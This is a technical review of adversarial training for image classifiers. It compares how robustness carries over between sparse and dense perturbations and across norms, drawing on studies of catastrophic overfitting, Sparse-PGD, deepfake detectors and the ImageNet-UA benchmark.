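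No single budget can test both claims about patterns. If ε is the same for sparse and dense attacks, the sparse threat model lies inside the dense one, because any change allowed to a tenth of the values is also allowed when all may change. But the sparse attacks are then weak, and raising their ε to match the strength of the dense attacks takes them outside the threat model of the network trained on dense attacks. The experiment therefore needs two versions, one with equal ε and one with matched strength. The table gives the matched budgets, calculated from the rules of Godfrey and colleagues, assuming those rules hold for adversarially trained networks.

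| Share of values | Number | Highest sparsity index | Matched ℓ∞ budget | Matched ℓ2 budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 3,072 | 55.4 | 8/255 | 0.50 |
| 30% | 922 | 30.4 | 27/255 | 0.91 |
| 10% | 307 | 17.5 | 80/255 | 1.58 |
| 5% | 154 | 12.4 | 160/255 | 2.24 |

Below a share of about 3%, matching under ℓ∞ becomes impossible, because the budget would exceed the full range from black to maximum brightness.

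The fixed-budget version tests the claim about the search. If the densely trained network survives the full attack on many images but fails under a restricted attack on those same images, then the full search missed sparse perturbations inside the threat model. If thorough attacks found no such images, the claim would fail for that norm and budget. Better results in the 10% column from the network trained on 10% of the values would not be enough to support the claim, because that network had an easier task and a specialist doing better at it is consistent with every view.

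The linear case gives a baseline for the matched version, which tests extrapolation. In the 100-value example, an ℓ∞ attack of 0.1 on all values reduces the one-weight classifier's margin by 0.1 and the evenly weighted classifier's by 1.0. An attack of 1 on ten random values causes the same average reductions, although the one-weight classifier loses nothing nine times in ten and 1.0 otherwise. Both kinds of training therefore favour the one-weight classifier, and geometry alone predicts a fairly flat matrix. If the attacker could choose the ten values, the one-weight classifier would lose 1.0 every time. Random selection keeps this advantage of sparse attacks out of the comparison.

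If accuracy instead peaks on the diagonal and falls as the test index moves away from the training index in either direction, that would be good evidence that networks learn the perturbation patterns seen in training. If networks trained on large sparse changes also resist small dense ones, but networks trained on small dense changes don't resist large sparse ones, that would suggest that robustness depends on the size of the change per value, which is what the MNIST thresholds respond to.

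If every row stayed well above the row for an ordinarily trained network, even far from the diagonal, strict pattern-specific robustness would be hard to defend. But uniformly high robustness across the matrix would fit both the geometric view and the feature view. To distinguish between those two, researchers would need to measure features directly, for example with test sets like those Li and Li used to track robust and non-robust features.

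As a control, every column should include a gradient-free attack to check for gradient masking. The table also needs a control row for a network trained on random noise confined to the same shares of values, to show whether the gains depend on choosing perturbations that fool the network.

### The nearest published experiments

Maiya, Ehrlich and colleagues (2021), in *A Frequency Perspective of Adversarial Robustness*, used a very similar design but varied frequency instead of sparsity. To separate the frequencies, they used the discrete cosine transform, which writes a block of 8 by 8 pixels as a sum of 64 wave patterns, from smooth to finely detailed. They kept the norm and budget fixed and trained one network for each of four frequency bands, using only perturbations in that band, and then 64 more, one for each frequency. They tested every network against every frequency on CIFAR-10,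 ImageNet and TinyImageNet.

The networks did well against the frequencies they had trained on. Those trained on middle or high frequencies also withstood a fairly broad range of others, while those trained on low frequencies were robust to a narrower range.

Both the learned-pattern view and the geometric view predict the good results on the diagonal, so those results don't favor either one. Training on one band includes no perturbations in the other directions, so it does not constrain the loss there. Training on random sets of values avoids this problem because each value is perturbed at some point. The columns also differ in difficulty, since the same ε does more damage at some frequencies than at others.

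The experiment shows a limit of the sparsity index. Under ℓ∞, the sign step gives an index near the maximum at every frequency, so all the CIFAR-10 networks trained on about equally dense perturbations, yet they ended up with different strengths. If networks do learn patterns, the index does not capture everything they learn. The sign step also puts part of each perturbation into other frequencies, so the bands are not perfectly separate.

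Maiya and colleagues also divided the perturbation budget unequally among four frequency bands. The network trained with larger low-frequency perturbations came closest to matching ordinary adversarial training's robustness to PGD, so training may not need to cover all patterns equally. But on CIFAR-10, shifting most of the budget to low frequencies eventually made robustness fall steeply.

The closest result on sparsity itself is in a footnote by Tramèr and Boneh. Their ℓ1 attack changes many values at each step, choosing those with the largest gradients, and a setting controls how many. When they kept that setting constant during CIFAR-10 training, the network "overfits and fails to achieve general robustness". They solved the problem by drawing the setting at random for each attack, so that a step changed between the top 0.5% and the top 20% of values, or about 15 to 614 values in a CIFAR-10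 image.

The norm and budget stayed the same, so this failure is what the pattern view predicts within a single threat model. However, the footnote gives no accuracies for the failed network. Tramèr and Boneh also found that ten steps were too few for a strong ℓ1 attack and doubled the number, so a weak search for adversarial examples may have contributed to the failure.

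## Tests within one norm

Croce and Hein had the same problem as Tramèr and Boneh when they trained networks on ℓ1 perturbations, and they reported it in more detail. They used the same norm and budget for the training and test attacks, so differences in geometry between norms cannot explain a network's failure in this experiment.

### A collapse in ℓ1 training

The training attack was SLIDE. Tramèr and Boneh designed this ℓ1 attack because ordinary PGD changes only one value per step under ℓ1, which makes it very inefficient. By default, each step of SLIDE changes the 1% of values with the largest gradients, about 31 values, all by the same amount.

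Croce and Hein trained a CIFAR-10 network with ten SLIDE steps per image and a budget of 12. During training they measured its accuracy under the same ten-step attack and under 100 steps of their own attack, ℓ1-APGD. At first the network resisted both. Around iteration 4,000, its accuracy under ℓ1-APGD fell to almost 0%, while its accuracy under SLIDE stayed high. The drop occurred on training images as well as test images, so the network had not simply memorised its training set. When SLIDE changed 5% of the values at each step, accuracy under ℓ1-APGD did not collapse, but the final robust accuracy was only about 50%.

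Training with ten steps of ℓ1-APGD worked better. This attack takes the same kind of step as SLIDE but varies how many values each step changes. In training, the first step changes 5% of the image's values. Each later step changes two thirds as many values as the best perturbation found so far, so the steps become sparser as that perturbation does. The step size starts at the whole budget of 12 and shrinks when the perturbation stops getting sparser. The attack searches separately for each image, so images in the same training batch can receive perturbations of different sparsity.

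The table compares the three training runs, with each attack's standard settings.

| Training attack (ten steps) | Values changed per step | Projection | Step size | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLIDE, 1% | 31 | approximate | fixed | near 0% |
| SLIDE, 5% | 154 | approximate | fixed | about 50% |
| ℓ1-APGD | 154 at first, then adaptive | exact | adaptive | 59.7% |

Croce and Hein had "no final explanation" for the collapse, but they hypothesized that standard ℓ1 attacks produce examples "of a certain sparsity level with little variation", so training never explores the whole threat model. This hypothesis is very close to the pattern view, and it came two years before Liang and colleagues' papers.

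The strength of the training attack alone does not explain the results. Croce and Hein compared five settings of SLIDE on 12 networks, and on eight of them the attack was strongest when it changed 1% of the values. They attribute the lower accuracy of the network trained with the 5% setting to a weaker training attack. But the network that collapsed was trained with the 1% setting, which is usually stronger. So the sparsity of the steps seems to matter apart from the attack's average strength.

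However, SLIDE's strongest setting depends on the network. For three networks trained at least partly on ℓ1 perturbations, SLIDE was strongest when it changed 3% of the values. The network trained with ℓ1-APGD kept 66.6% accuracy when SLIDE changed 1% of the values, 64.4% at 3% and 65.7% at 10%. The 1% attack may therefore become relatively weak as a network learns to resist ℓ1 perturbations, and that weakness would make it a poor training attack.

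The projection is another possible cause. SLIDE projects onto the ℓ1 budget, then clips to the pixel range. Suppose two pixel values are 0.9 and 0.5, the budget is 0.6, and a step tries to raise both by 0.6. Projecting onto the budget leaves a rise of 0.3 for each. Clipping then cuts the first rise to 0.1, because the value cannot exceed 1, so the attack uses only 0.4 of the 0.6 budget. The exact projection raises the values by 0.1 and 0.5, which uses the full budget.

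In simulations on random images, Croce and Hein found that SLIDE's shortcut wasted much of the budget when a step changed fewer than about 50 values. Going from 31 values to 154 therefore made the steps less sparse and reduced this waste, and either change could have prevented the collapse. Results from a network trained with 1% steps and the exact projection would help separate the two, as would the sparsity of the perturbations that broke the collapsed network, but Croce and Hein report neither.

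The comparison between 50% and 59.7% is even less controlled, because ℓ1-APGD differs from SLIDE in its projection, step size and overall strength as well as in the variety of its steps. ℓ1-APGD found more damaging perturbations in 25 steps than SLIDE did in 100. The network that reached 59.7% also trained for 100 epochs, while the curves showing the collapse cover 30.

### Sparse steps as the cause

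Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2023) gave a firmer explanation in *Towards Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training against ℓ1 Bounded Adversarial Attacks*. SLIDE and similar attacks use coordinate descent, which changes only a few chosen values at each step. According to their analysis, this strongly biases the attacks towards sparse perturbations, and a network can overfit to these and become vulnerable to relatively dense ones. They also found that catastrophic overfitting is more likely under ℓ1 than under ℓ2 or ℓ∞.

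The proposed remedy, Fast-EG-ℓ1, takes a single step along the gradient, as an ℓ2 attack would, and then projects the result onto an ℓ1 budget. The step changes every input value with a nonzero gradient, and the projection then removes the smallest changes.

On CIFAR-10 with a test budget of 12, this training reached 50.27% accuracy under AutoAttack, without a collapse. Six other fast training methods reached between 31.84% and 48.35%. Multi-step APGD training reached 55.77% but took 2.58 hours instead of 0.67.

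These results fit the pattern view, but Fast-EG-ℓ1 also changes the size of the training perturbations. The 50.27% accuracy came from a training budget of 24, twice the test budget. With a training budget of 12, accuracy was 38.15%, hardly better than the 36.29% from a fast method with ordinary sparse steps and a random start.

A larger budget also makes the perturbations denser. The ℓ1 projection subtracts the same amount from the magnitude of every change and sets to zero any change smaller than that amount. For the gradient (2, −3, 6), a step of length 1 is (0.29, −0.43, 0.86). Projecting it onto an ℓ1 budget of 0.5 gives (0, −0.04, 0.46), with a sparsity index of 1.07. A budget of 1 gives (0.10, −0.24, 0.67), with an index of 1.40. The improvement from doubling the training budget could therefore come from larger perturbations, denser ones, or both.

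### Overfitting to a single ℓ∞ step

The best-known form of catastrophic overfitting occurs during ℓ∞ training with the fast gradient sign method (FGSM). FGSM takes one full-size step in the direction of the gradient's signs, so it requires far less computation than PGD.

FGSM uses the gradient at the clean image to predict the loss a full step away. Suppose the loss along the step is 0.2 + 4t(1 − t), where t is 0 at the clean image and 1 at the end of the step. The loss rises at t = 0, so FGSM moves all the way to t = 1, where the loss is back at 0.2. PGD with steps a quarter as long stops at t = 0.5, where the loss is 1.2. Training on the FGSM example cannot correct the high loss at t = 0.5, because the loss at t = 1 is already low. If the loss has this shape around most images, the network can satisfy the training objective without becoming robust.

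In this example, the perturbation left out of training is exactly half of the one used in training, so the two have the same sparsity index. Sparsity therefore does not explain why the network overfitted to the output of its training attack.

In a common remedy, Wong and co-authors added random noise of up to ε to each value before the FGSM step and then clipped the total change to ε. This helps, though less at larger ε. If the noise is independent of the gradient's signs, about half the values change by the full ε, and the changes to the rest are spread evenly between zero and ε. Without pixel limits, this lowers the sparsity index of a CIFAR-10 perturbation from 55.4 to about 51. The perturbations are still very dense, so the benefit probably comes from varying the size of the individual changes and the point at which the attack computes the gradient.

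GradAlign, a method by Andriushchenko and Flammarion, penalises the network when the gradient changes direction between the clean image and the perturbed one. The example shows such a change, with the slope going from 4 at the start of the step to −4 at the end. GradAlign makes the one-step search more accurate but requires more computation, and it does not show the network a wider range of sparsity.

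Sparsity does enter the explanation in *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio*, but as a property of the gradient. The paper measures the angle between the ℓ2 step, which follows the gradient, and the ℓ∞ step, which follows only its signs. For an input with n values,

cos(angle) = (sparsity index of the gradient) / √n

For the gradient (2, −3, 6), the index is 1.57 and the angle between the FGSM step and the gradient is about 25 degrees. If the gradient of a CIFAR-10 image is concentrated on about 31 values, the index is about 5.6 and the angle is 84 degrees, so the step is almost perpendicular to the gradient. The step changes thousands of values by the full 8/255 although their gradients are close to zero, and the gradient at the clean image poorly predicts the effect of such a change.

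In both this account and the one by Jiang and colleagues, the step is spread over a different number of input values than the gradient. An ℓ1 step changes a few values even when many matter, while FGSM changes every value even when few matter. The ℓ∞ account therefore predicts trouble when the search is badly matched to the network, but it doesn't imply that the network has learned to resist one level of sparsity.

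The evidence for it is partly a correlation. On CIFAR-10, a network trained with single ℓ∞ steps of 8/255 collapsed as its gradients grew, while a network trained and tested under ℓ2 remained stable and its gradients did not grow in this way. But the ℓ2 budget was 32/255, or about 0.125, a quarter of the usual one. A full ℓ∞ step of 8/255 is about 14 times as long in Euclidean distance. A one-step search is more accurate over a short distance, so the ℓ2 network may have remained stable because its perturbations were small.

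The paper's adaptive method chooses a lower p when the gradient is concentrated and a higher p otherwise. It has the same ambiguity, because lowering p at a fixed ε also shortens the step.

### The wrong pixels under ℓ0

Training on ℓ0 perturbations tests the role of sparsity more directly, because the budget limits how many values or pixels the attack may change. Zhong, Huang and Liu (2025) found in *Fast Adversarial Training against Sparse Attacks Requires Loss Smoothing* that training with a one-step ℓ0 attack performs poorly and leads to catastrophic overfitting.

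They trace the overfitting to the one-step attack's choice of which pixels to change. This choice is hard to get right because there are more than 10²³ ways to choose ten of the 1,024 pixels in a CIFAR-10 image, and the gradient at the clean image only indicates which pixels matter for very small changes. An ℓ0 attack may change a pixel from black to full brightness, after which other pixels may matter more.

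Zhong and colleagues also found that the loss landscape is craggier in ℓ0 training than in training with the other three norms, and concluded that fast training against sparse attacks requires smoothing the loss.

A network that collapses under ℓ0 fails against perturbations that are just as sparse as those in training but change different pixels. The sparsity index does not measure this difference in position. The failure supports a broad version of the pattern view, in which a narrow search leaves gaps in the network's robustness, but it counts against the narrower idea that sparsity determines those gaps.

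### A second solver on trained networks

All of these collapses involve a weak or narrow training attack. Liang and colleagues make a broader claim, which covers ordinary PGD training on any single distance. In its strong form, the claim is that such networks are robust only to the patterns seen in training. If that is true, a solver that finds different patterns should lower their accuracy much more.

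Liang and colleagues' comparison of PWCF with APGD tests this. They attacked three public CIFAR-10 networks, each under the norm used in its training, and ran each solver with both cross-entropy and margin loss. The table shows accuracy in per cent. In the last column, an image counts as correct only if the network withstands every APGD and PWCF attack on it.

| Norm and budget | Clean | APGD | PWCF | Square Attack | APGD and PWCF |
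|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1, 12 | 73.29 | 0.00 | 0.01 | 2.28 | 0.00 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 94.61 | 80.92 | 80.87 | 87.90 | 80.77 |
| ℓ∞, 0.03 | 90.81 | 67.33 | 68.17 | 71.60 | 67.26 |

Adding PWCF to APGD lowers accuracy by only 0.15 points for the ℓ2 network and 0.07 points for the ℓ∞ network. That is 15 and 7 images, respectively, if the figures cover the full test set of 10,000. Adding a second loss has a larger effect than adding a second solver. Under ℓ∞, APGD leaves 69.44% accuracy with cross-entropy alone and 67.33% with both losses.

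The solvers also succeed on nearly the same images. Under ℓ2, APGD turns correct predictions into errors on 13.69% of the test set, PWCF on 13.74%, and at least one of them on 13.84%. Both therefore succeed on 13.59% of the test set, or about 98% of the images that either can break. The corresponding share under ℓ∞ is about 96%. If a network has large gaps in its robustness to particular patterns, solvers that tend to produce different patterns should succeed on different images.

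Liang and colleagues also conclude from these numbers that evaluators who use too few solvers will overestimate robustness, because the combined attacks give the lowest accuracy, or tie for it, in every row. That is correct, but the overestimate is tiny for these two networks, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that PGD training protects only against familiar patterns.

However, Liang and colleagues did not show the perturbation patterns for these adversarially trained networks. Their histograms come from a network without adversarial training, where PWCF's perturbations varied more in sparsity than APGD's. On the adversarially trained networks, the two solvers' perturbations may have had a similar spread in sparsity, in which case the table provides little evidence about robustness to unfamiliar patterns. PWCF also worked badly with cross-entropy under ℓ∞, leaving 88.71% accuracy,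 so nearly all its success in that row came from one loss.

The ℓ2 row is more useful than the ℓ∞ row for judging the role of sparsity. Under ℓ∞, the most damaging perturbations are usually dense, so a network that had learned to resist only dense ones would still do well. Under ℓ2, an attacker who changes fewer values can change each one more, so sparse and dense perturbations can be about equally strong.

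The ℓ1 network loses all its accuracy under the norm it trained on, but this reflects a known training failure and is not good evidence for the pattern view. PWCF's wider range of patterns does not explain the loss, since APGD with the margin loss is enough to reduce accuracy to 0.00%, and even the gradient-free Square Attack leaves only 2.28%. Maini and co-authors trained the network with an ℓ1 version of PGD. Croce and Hein note that Maini's group had themselves reported severe gradient masking and less than 8% robust accuracy from such training.

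A better ℓ1 training attack avoids that failure. Croce and Hein trained a network with ℓ1-APGD and tested it against five other attacks. The strongest, B&B, starts from a misclassified image and moves back towards the original. It reduced accuracy to 59.9%, compared with 60.3% under ℓ1-APGD with many more steps than in training. Accuracy was 59.7% when each image was scored on the worst of the five attacks. Croce and Hein suspect slight overfitting to the training attack, but the difference is less than one percentage point.

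For comparison, Croce and Hein cite an earlier ℓ1-trained model from another group, whose accuracy under B&B was less than half its accuracy under the attack used in training. Liang and colleagues wrote that ℓ1 attacks seem to be strong even against ℓ1-trained models. That was true of the model they tested, but Croce and Hein's results show that training on a single distance does not always leave a model this vulnerable.

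### Deepfake detectors trained on one attack

A study of deepfake detectors seems to offer stronger support for the view that adversarial training gives robustness only to the perturbation patterns seen in training. In *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (2026) trained five detectors to tell real faces from synthetic ones and attacked them with PGD, FGSM and FPBA, an attack that combines changes to an image's pixels with changes to its frequencies. All three attacks had the same ℓ∞ budget of 9/255, so they shared a threat model.

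The table shows how often each attack succeeded, in per cent, averaged over the five detectors. Lower figures mean better robustness.

| Attack used in training | PGD | FGSM | FPBA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.6 | 71.7 | 85.8 |
| PGD | 0.1 | 31.1 | 29.5 |
| FGSM | 50.6 | 0.4 | 43.4 |
| FPBA | 52.3 | 32.1 | 1.4 |
| All three | 0.1 | 1.6 | 1.8 |

Training on PGD reduced the success rate of PGD attacks from 99.6% to 0.1%, and the average success rate over all three attacks from 85.7% to 20.2%. Serrano and colleagues report a reduction from 99.6% to 20.2%, which compares the PGD figure before this training with the three-attack average after it. The paper's results for individual detectors, some as low as 0.01, are percentages rather than fractions, because their averages match the summary figures elsewhere in the paper.

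The detectors became almost immune to the attack they had trained on but stayed fairly vulnerable to the others. FGSM is the weakest of the three attacks against undefended detectors, yet it succeeded 31.1% of the time against detectors trained on PGD. Both attacks change nearly the whole image, so a difference in sparsity probably doesn't explain this result. Every form of training made every attack less successful than it was against undefended detectors, so some robustness carried over.

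However, this differed from standard adversarial training, which recomputes the perturbations as the model changes. Serrano and colleagues generated the perturbed images once, using detectors trained only on clean images, then trained new detectors from scratch on a mixture of 80% clean and 20% perturbed images. The test perturbations also came from the undefended detectors, so nobody attacked the new detectors directly, even in the tests that the paper calls white-box, a term for attacks with full access to the target.

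This probably explains why the success rates on familiar attacks are so close to zero. The new detectors could learn to recognise the traces of one attack on one fixed network. With only two classes, those traces may reveal the true class, because an attack pushes a fake image towards "real" and a real image towards "fake". A detector can use the direction of the push to classify the image correctly without being robust to new attacks. This shortcut is harder to use in standard adversarial training, where the attack changes with the network.

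Varying the source of the perturbations gives some support to this explanation. When Serrano and colleagues generated the PGD training examples with several detector architectures instead of one, the three attacks became less successful on average. When the test examples were made with a different architecture than the target's, the average success rate fell from 34.2% to 14.4%. The attack and the budget were the same, so the detectors trained on examples from one architecture had been relying partly on traces specific to it.

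Training on two attacks and testing on the third gave mixed results. PGD succeeded 29.7% of the time against detectors trained on both FGSM and FPBA, compared with just over 50% against detectors trained on either alone. But FPBA succeeded more often against detectors trained on both PGD and FGSM (35.7%) than against those trained on PGD alone (29.5%).

Nearly all these gains disappeared on a second collection of deepfakes, Celeb-DF-V2. There the three attacks succeeded on average 53% of the time against undefended detectors and 58.4% against detectors trained on PGD. These rates include images that a detector would misclassify without an attack, and all the detectors were less accurate on the new collection.

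## Tests across norms and other attacks

The deepfake attacks all stayed within one ℓ∞ budget. Attacks under a different norm usually do more damage, and how much more depends heavily on the norm used in training.

### ℓ1 attacks on CIFAR-10

Croce and Hein published the clearest measurements in 2021. They attacked 1,000 CIFAR-10 test images with an ℓ1 version of AutoAttack. Two of the networks they tested came from Engstrom and co-authors and had the same architecture, but one was trained under ℓ2 and the other under ℓ∞. The table gives the networks' accuracy in per cent.

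| Training norm | Architecture | Clean | ℓ1 budget 8 | ℓ1 budget 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ1 | ResNet-18 | 87.1 | 70.6 | 60.3 |
| ℓ2 | ResNet-18 | 89.1 | 42.9 | 24.0 |
| ℓ2 | ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | 91.5 | 44.2 | 26.9 |
| ℓ∞ | ResNet-18 | 83.8 | 21.0 | 7.6 |
| ℓ∞ | ResNet-50 (Engstrom) | 88.7 | 16.0 | 4.9 |

Accuracy falls as the training norm moves from ℓ1 to ℓ2 to ℓ∞. Architecture doesn't explain this, because the order is the same within each size of network. Gradient masking doesn't explain it either, because the gradient-free Square Attack gives the same order. At a budget of 12, it leaves 71.8% accuracy for the ℓ1 network, 52.7% for Engstrom's ℓ2 network and 28.0% for Engstrom's ℓ∞ network.

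Engstrom's ℓ2 network is about 5.5 times as accurate as the ℓ∞ network at a budget of 12, but only 2.8 times as accurate at a budget of 8. In percentage points, however, the gap is wider at 8 (28.2) than at 12 (22.0).

Even the weakest figures are far above what geometry guarantees, since an ℓ1 budget of 8 is 255 times the guaranteed radius of 0.031. But Croce and Hein did not include an ordinarily trained network, so their figures alone don't show how much of the remaining accuracy is due to ℓ∞ training.

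The order also holds on two harder datasets. On CIFAR-100, an ℓ2-trained network kept 12.1% accuracy at a budget of 12, and an ℓ∞-trained one kept 3.1%. On ImageNet, at a budget of 60, Engstrom's ℓ2 network kept 40.5% and their ℓ∞ network kept 4.4%, although the ℓ∞ network was more accurate on clean images.

### Sparse and dense steps within one ℓ1 budget

Croce and Hein also varied how many values the SLIDE attack changes at each step, with the ℓ1 budget fixed at 12. The table shows percentage accuracy after 100 steps for the ℓ1-trained network and the two Engstrom networks.

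| Share of values changed per step | ℓ1-trained | ℓ2-trained | ℓ∞-trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 74.5 | 49.6 | 34.0 |
| 0.3% | 70.1 | 40.0 | 23.6 |
| 1% | 66.6 | 35.1 | 14.2 |
| 3% | 64.4 | 47.4 | 17.0 |
| 10% | 65.7 | 67.4 | 59.4 |

When each step changes 10% of the values, the three networks are within eight points of one another, and the ℓ2 network is slightly ahead of the ℓ1 network. When each step changes only 1%, the gap between the best and worst networks is more than 52 points. The ℓ∞ network therefore does well against ℓ1 attacks that spread their changes over many values and badly against those that concentrate them on a few, as the pattern view predicts.

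Geometry explains the same numbers. Spreading a budget of 12 evenly over 10% of the values changes each by about 10/255, barely more than the usual ℓ∞ training limit. Spreading it over 1% changes each by about 99/255. The Euclidean length rises as well, from 0.68 to 2.16, which takes the perturbation further outside the ℓ2 threat model. (These are figures for a single set of values. Later steps can choose different ones, so the finished perturbation may be denser than any one step.)

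An ℓ∞-trained network may also have a more concentrated gradient, as in the linear case. Changing many values equally would then use most of the perturbation budget on values that have little effect. When each step changes fewer than 1% of the values, the attack becomes weaker against all three networks, probably because it progresses slowly.

### Recolouring a few pixels

The experiments in *Sparse-PGD* include the missing comparison with an undefended network. The attacker may change up to 20 of a CIFAR-10 image's 1,024 pixels, each to any colour. The attack updates the colours with sign steps, as in ℓ∞ PGD. To choose the pixels, it keeps a score for every pixel, adjusts the scores using the gradient, and changes the pixels with the highest scores. If the choice of pixels stays the same for three steps without success, the attack draws new scores at random.

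The full evaluation runs two versions of this attack and a gradient-free random search, each for up to 10,000 iterations. An image counts as correct only if the network classifies it correctly under all three attacks. The table gives the resulting accuracies in per cent, with ranges where there were several networks. Each ℓ0 network was trained separately for the pixel count in its column.

| Training | Networks | 10 pixels | 15 pixels | 20 pixels |
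|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 4 | 22.6–25.0 | 11.3–13.0 | 5.3–6.7 |
| ℓ2, 0.5 | 4 | 30.6–43.8 | 13.8–25.5 | 4.9–14.1 |
| ℓ1, 12 | 2 | 43.2–45.9 | 28.0–29.0 | 16.8–16.9 |
| ℓ0, with an older attack | 2 | 13.9–15.1 | 5.6–7.1 | 2.4–4.5 |
| ℓ0, with Sparse-PGD | 2 | 57.4–71.6 | 37.6–63.7 | 36.2–61.7 |

When an attack can change ten pixels, ℓ∞ training raises accuracy from 0.5% to more than 22%, even though the attack changes far fewer values than a typical training perturbation and changes them by much more. This is hard to explain if training gives robustness only to the patterns seen in training. At 20 pixels most of the benefit is gone, so testing only at that budget would suggest that almost no robustness carries over.

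The improvement is consistent with sparse attacks being the weak point of ℓ∞-trained networks, as *Auto-ART* found for RobustBench models in 2026. An attacker must change more pixels to defeat an ℓ∞-trained network than an ordinary one, but changing 2% of the pixels still brings accuracy below 7%.

The ranking of ℓ2 and ℓ∞ training can also change with the number of pixels. In one pair of networks that share an architecture and training method and differ mainly in the norm, the ℓ2 network is ahead at 10 pixels (30.6% against 25.0%), but the ℓ∞ network is ahead at 20 (6.7% against 4.9%).

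The ℓ1 networks do best among those not trained on ℓ0 attacks, but they lose most of their accuracy when an attack changes 20 pixels. With three colour channels, 20 pixels contain 60 values, so the total change can reach 60, five times the ℓ1 training budget. Training on sparse perturbations doesn't protect a network against much larger sparse changes.

Training on the right number of pixels does not guarantee robustness either. One network trained with the older ℓ0 attack kept 61.1% accuracy against that kind of attack at 20 pixels, but only 4.5% against the full ensemble. Both test attacks could change the same number of pixels, so the difference must come from which pixels they changed and what colours they gave them.

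*Sparse-PGD* tests the ℓ0-trained networks against changes to scattered and grouped pixels, but not against dense ℓ2 or ℓ∞ perturbations. It therefore doesn't show whether training against large changes in a few places also protects against small changes across the whole image.

### Patches inside the pixel budget

Grouping the changed pixels gives an unusually direct test of robustness within a threat model. *Sparse-PGD* tests an ImageNet-100 network trained against changes to as many as 1,200 scattered pixels. The network kept 61.2% accuracy when the attack could change any 200 pixels, but only 10.0% when the 200 pixels had to form two 10-by-10 patches.

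Two such patches cover at most 200 pixels, so the general attack could have produced all of those perturbations. It evidently missed successful ones for about half of the 500 test images. The patches were also well within the 1,200-pixel limit used in training, so the inner search had left the network highly vulnerable to perturbations it was allowed to use. The difference in accuracy between the two attacks was smaller on CIFAR-10, where a network had 61.7% accuracy against 20 scattered pixels and 46.7% against two 3-by-3 patches, which cover at most 18 pixels.

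This again supports the broad version of the pattern view, in which a narrow search during training leaves the model vulnerable to perturbations the search missed. Geometric differences between norms cannot explain the failure, because the patches satisfy the same pixel limit. Sparsity doesn't explain it either, since 200 pixels can have the same sparsity index whether they are scattered or grouped.

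However, the network may not be especially weak against patches. A 10-by-10 patch has about 46,000 possible positions in a 224-by-224 image, far fewer than the possible sets of 200 separate pixels. The general attack might be unable to find scattered perturbations that are equally damaging. Training directly on two patches raised ImageNet-100 accuracy against them from 10.0% to 35.8%, so training with the more focused search at least helped the network resist that part of the threat model.

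### Warped and compressed images

An attacker can also alter an image in ways that a pixel norm describes poorly. Kang and colleagues included two such attacks, elastic and JPEG, alongside the three norms in their 2019 transfer study. They trained each ResNet-50 network on ImageNet-100 against one attack type, then tested it against all five over a range of budgets.

Elastic training with a maximum displacement of four pixels or more lowered accuracy against every other type of attack. If adversarial training gives robustness only to the patterns seen in training, it should help little against unfamiliar attacks, but there is no obvious reason it should make a network more vulnerable to them. A conflict between the threat models would explain the drop, although the loss of clean accuracy that usually comes with strong training could have contributed.

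Training under ℓ2 transferred better to other attacks than training under ℓ∞. Kang and colleagues compared networks trained with ℓ2 budgets from about 1.2 to 18.8 and networks trained with ℓ∞ budgets from 1/255 to 16/255. Across these ranges, the ℓ2 networks were slightly less accurate under ℓ∞ attacks and more accurate under all the others.

### More ℓ∞ training, less general robustness

The same group measured this pattern with a larger benchmark, ImageNet-UA. *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kang, Sun and colleagues, 2019) introduces the benchmark, which consists of attacks that defenders should not train on. It uses ℓ1, elastic and JPEG attacks, along with three that add adversarial fog, snow or a striped texture called Gabor noise. In the snow attack, the optimiser adjusts the brightness and direction of the flakes to cause an error.

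To make results comparable across attacks of different strengths, each score is a network's accuracy summed over six budgets, divided by the sum of the best accuracies that training directly on the attack achieved at those budgets, times 100. A score near 100 means that the network does about as well as networks trained on that attack. The last column averages the scores for the six held-out attacks.

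| Training | Clean accuracy (%) | ℓ∞ score | ℓ2 score | Held-out attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 86.7 | 7.3 | 17.2 | 14.0 |
| ℓ∞, 4/255 | 83.9 | 72.1 | 73.6 | 42.3 |
| ℓ∞, 8/255 | 79.8 | 82.6 | 72.0 | 42.2 |
| ℓ∞, 16/255 | 74.5 | 89.1 | 60.0 | 37.5 |
| ℓ∞, 32/255 | 70.8 | 88.1 | 41.9 | 31.8 |
| ℓ2, about 4.7 | 82.3 | 72.9 | 82.0 | 46.8 |
| ℓ2, about 9.4 | 76.8 | 79.6 | 88.5 | 50.7 |
| ℓ2, about 18.8 | 68.3 | 80.4 | 87.7 | 50.5 |

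ℓ∞ training at 4/255 triples the held-out score of an ordinary network. Raising the training budget to 32/255 improves the ℓ∞ score by another 16 points, but costs more than 31 points under ℓ2 and more than ten on the held-out attacks. An evaluator who measured only ℓ∞ robustness would see an improvement.

Lower clean accuracy cannot fully explain the decline, because the network with the largest ℓ2 budget has a held-out score of 50.5 despite being less accurate on clean images than any of the ℓ∞ networks. A lack of small training perturbations doesn't explain it either, because each training attack had a random size between zero and the full budget.

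Kang and colleagues suggest that ℓ∞ training at large budgets begins to fit ℓ∞ distortions at the expense of other kinds. This resembles the pattern view, but ℓ∞ training perturbations should be dense at every budget, so a change in their sparsity is unlikely to be the reason. A more specific explanation comes from the linear formula, in which a larger ε pushes the model more strongly to rely on fewer input values.

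Some networks became more resistant to adversarial perturbations without any adversarial training, though the adversarially trained networks gained considerably more. AugMix, which trains on random mixtures of altered images, raised a ResNet-50's held-out score from 13.2 to 23.2 and its ℓ1 score from 20.1 to 34.3.

### What an average can hide

A later version of *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries* (Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues, 2019), which kept the original title and date, moved the benchmark to the full ImageNet collection and a different set of attacks. It averages accuracy over eight attacks at medium strength: elastic, JPEG, snow, Gabor, coloured polygons, wood-like rings, uneven pixelation and shifted colour bands. An ordinary ResNet-50 scored 1.6%, one adversarially trained with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 scored 10.0%, and one trained with an ℓ2 budget of 5 scored 13.9%.

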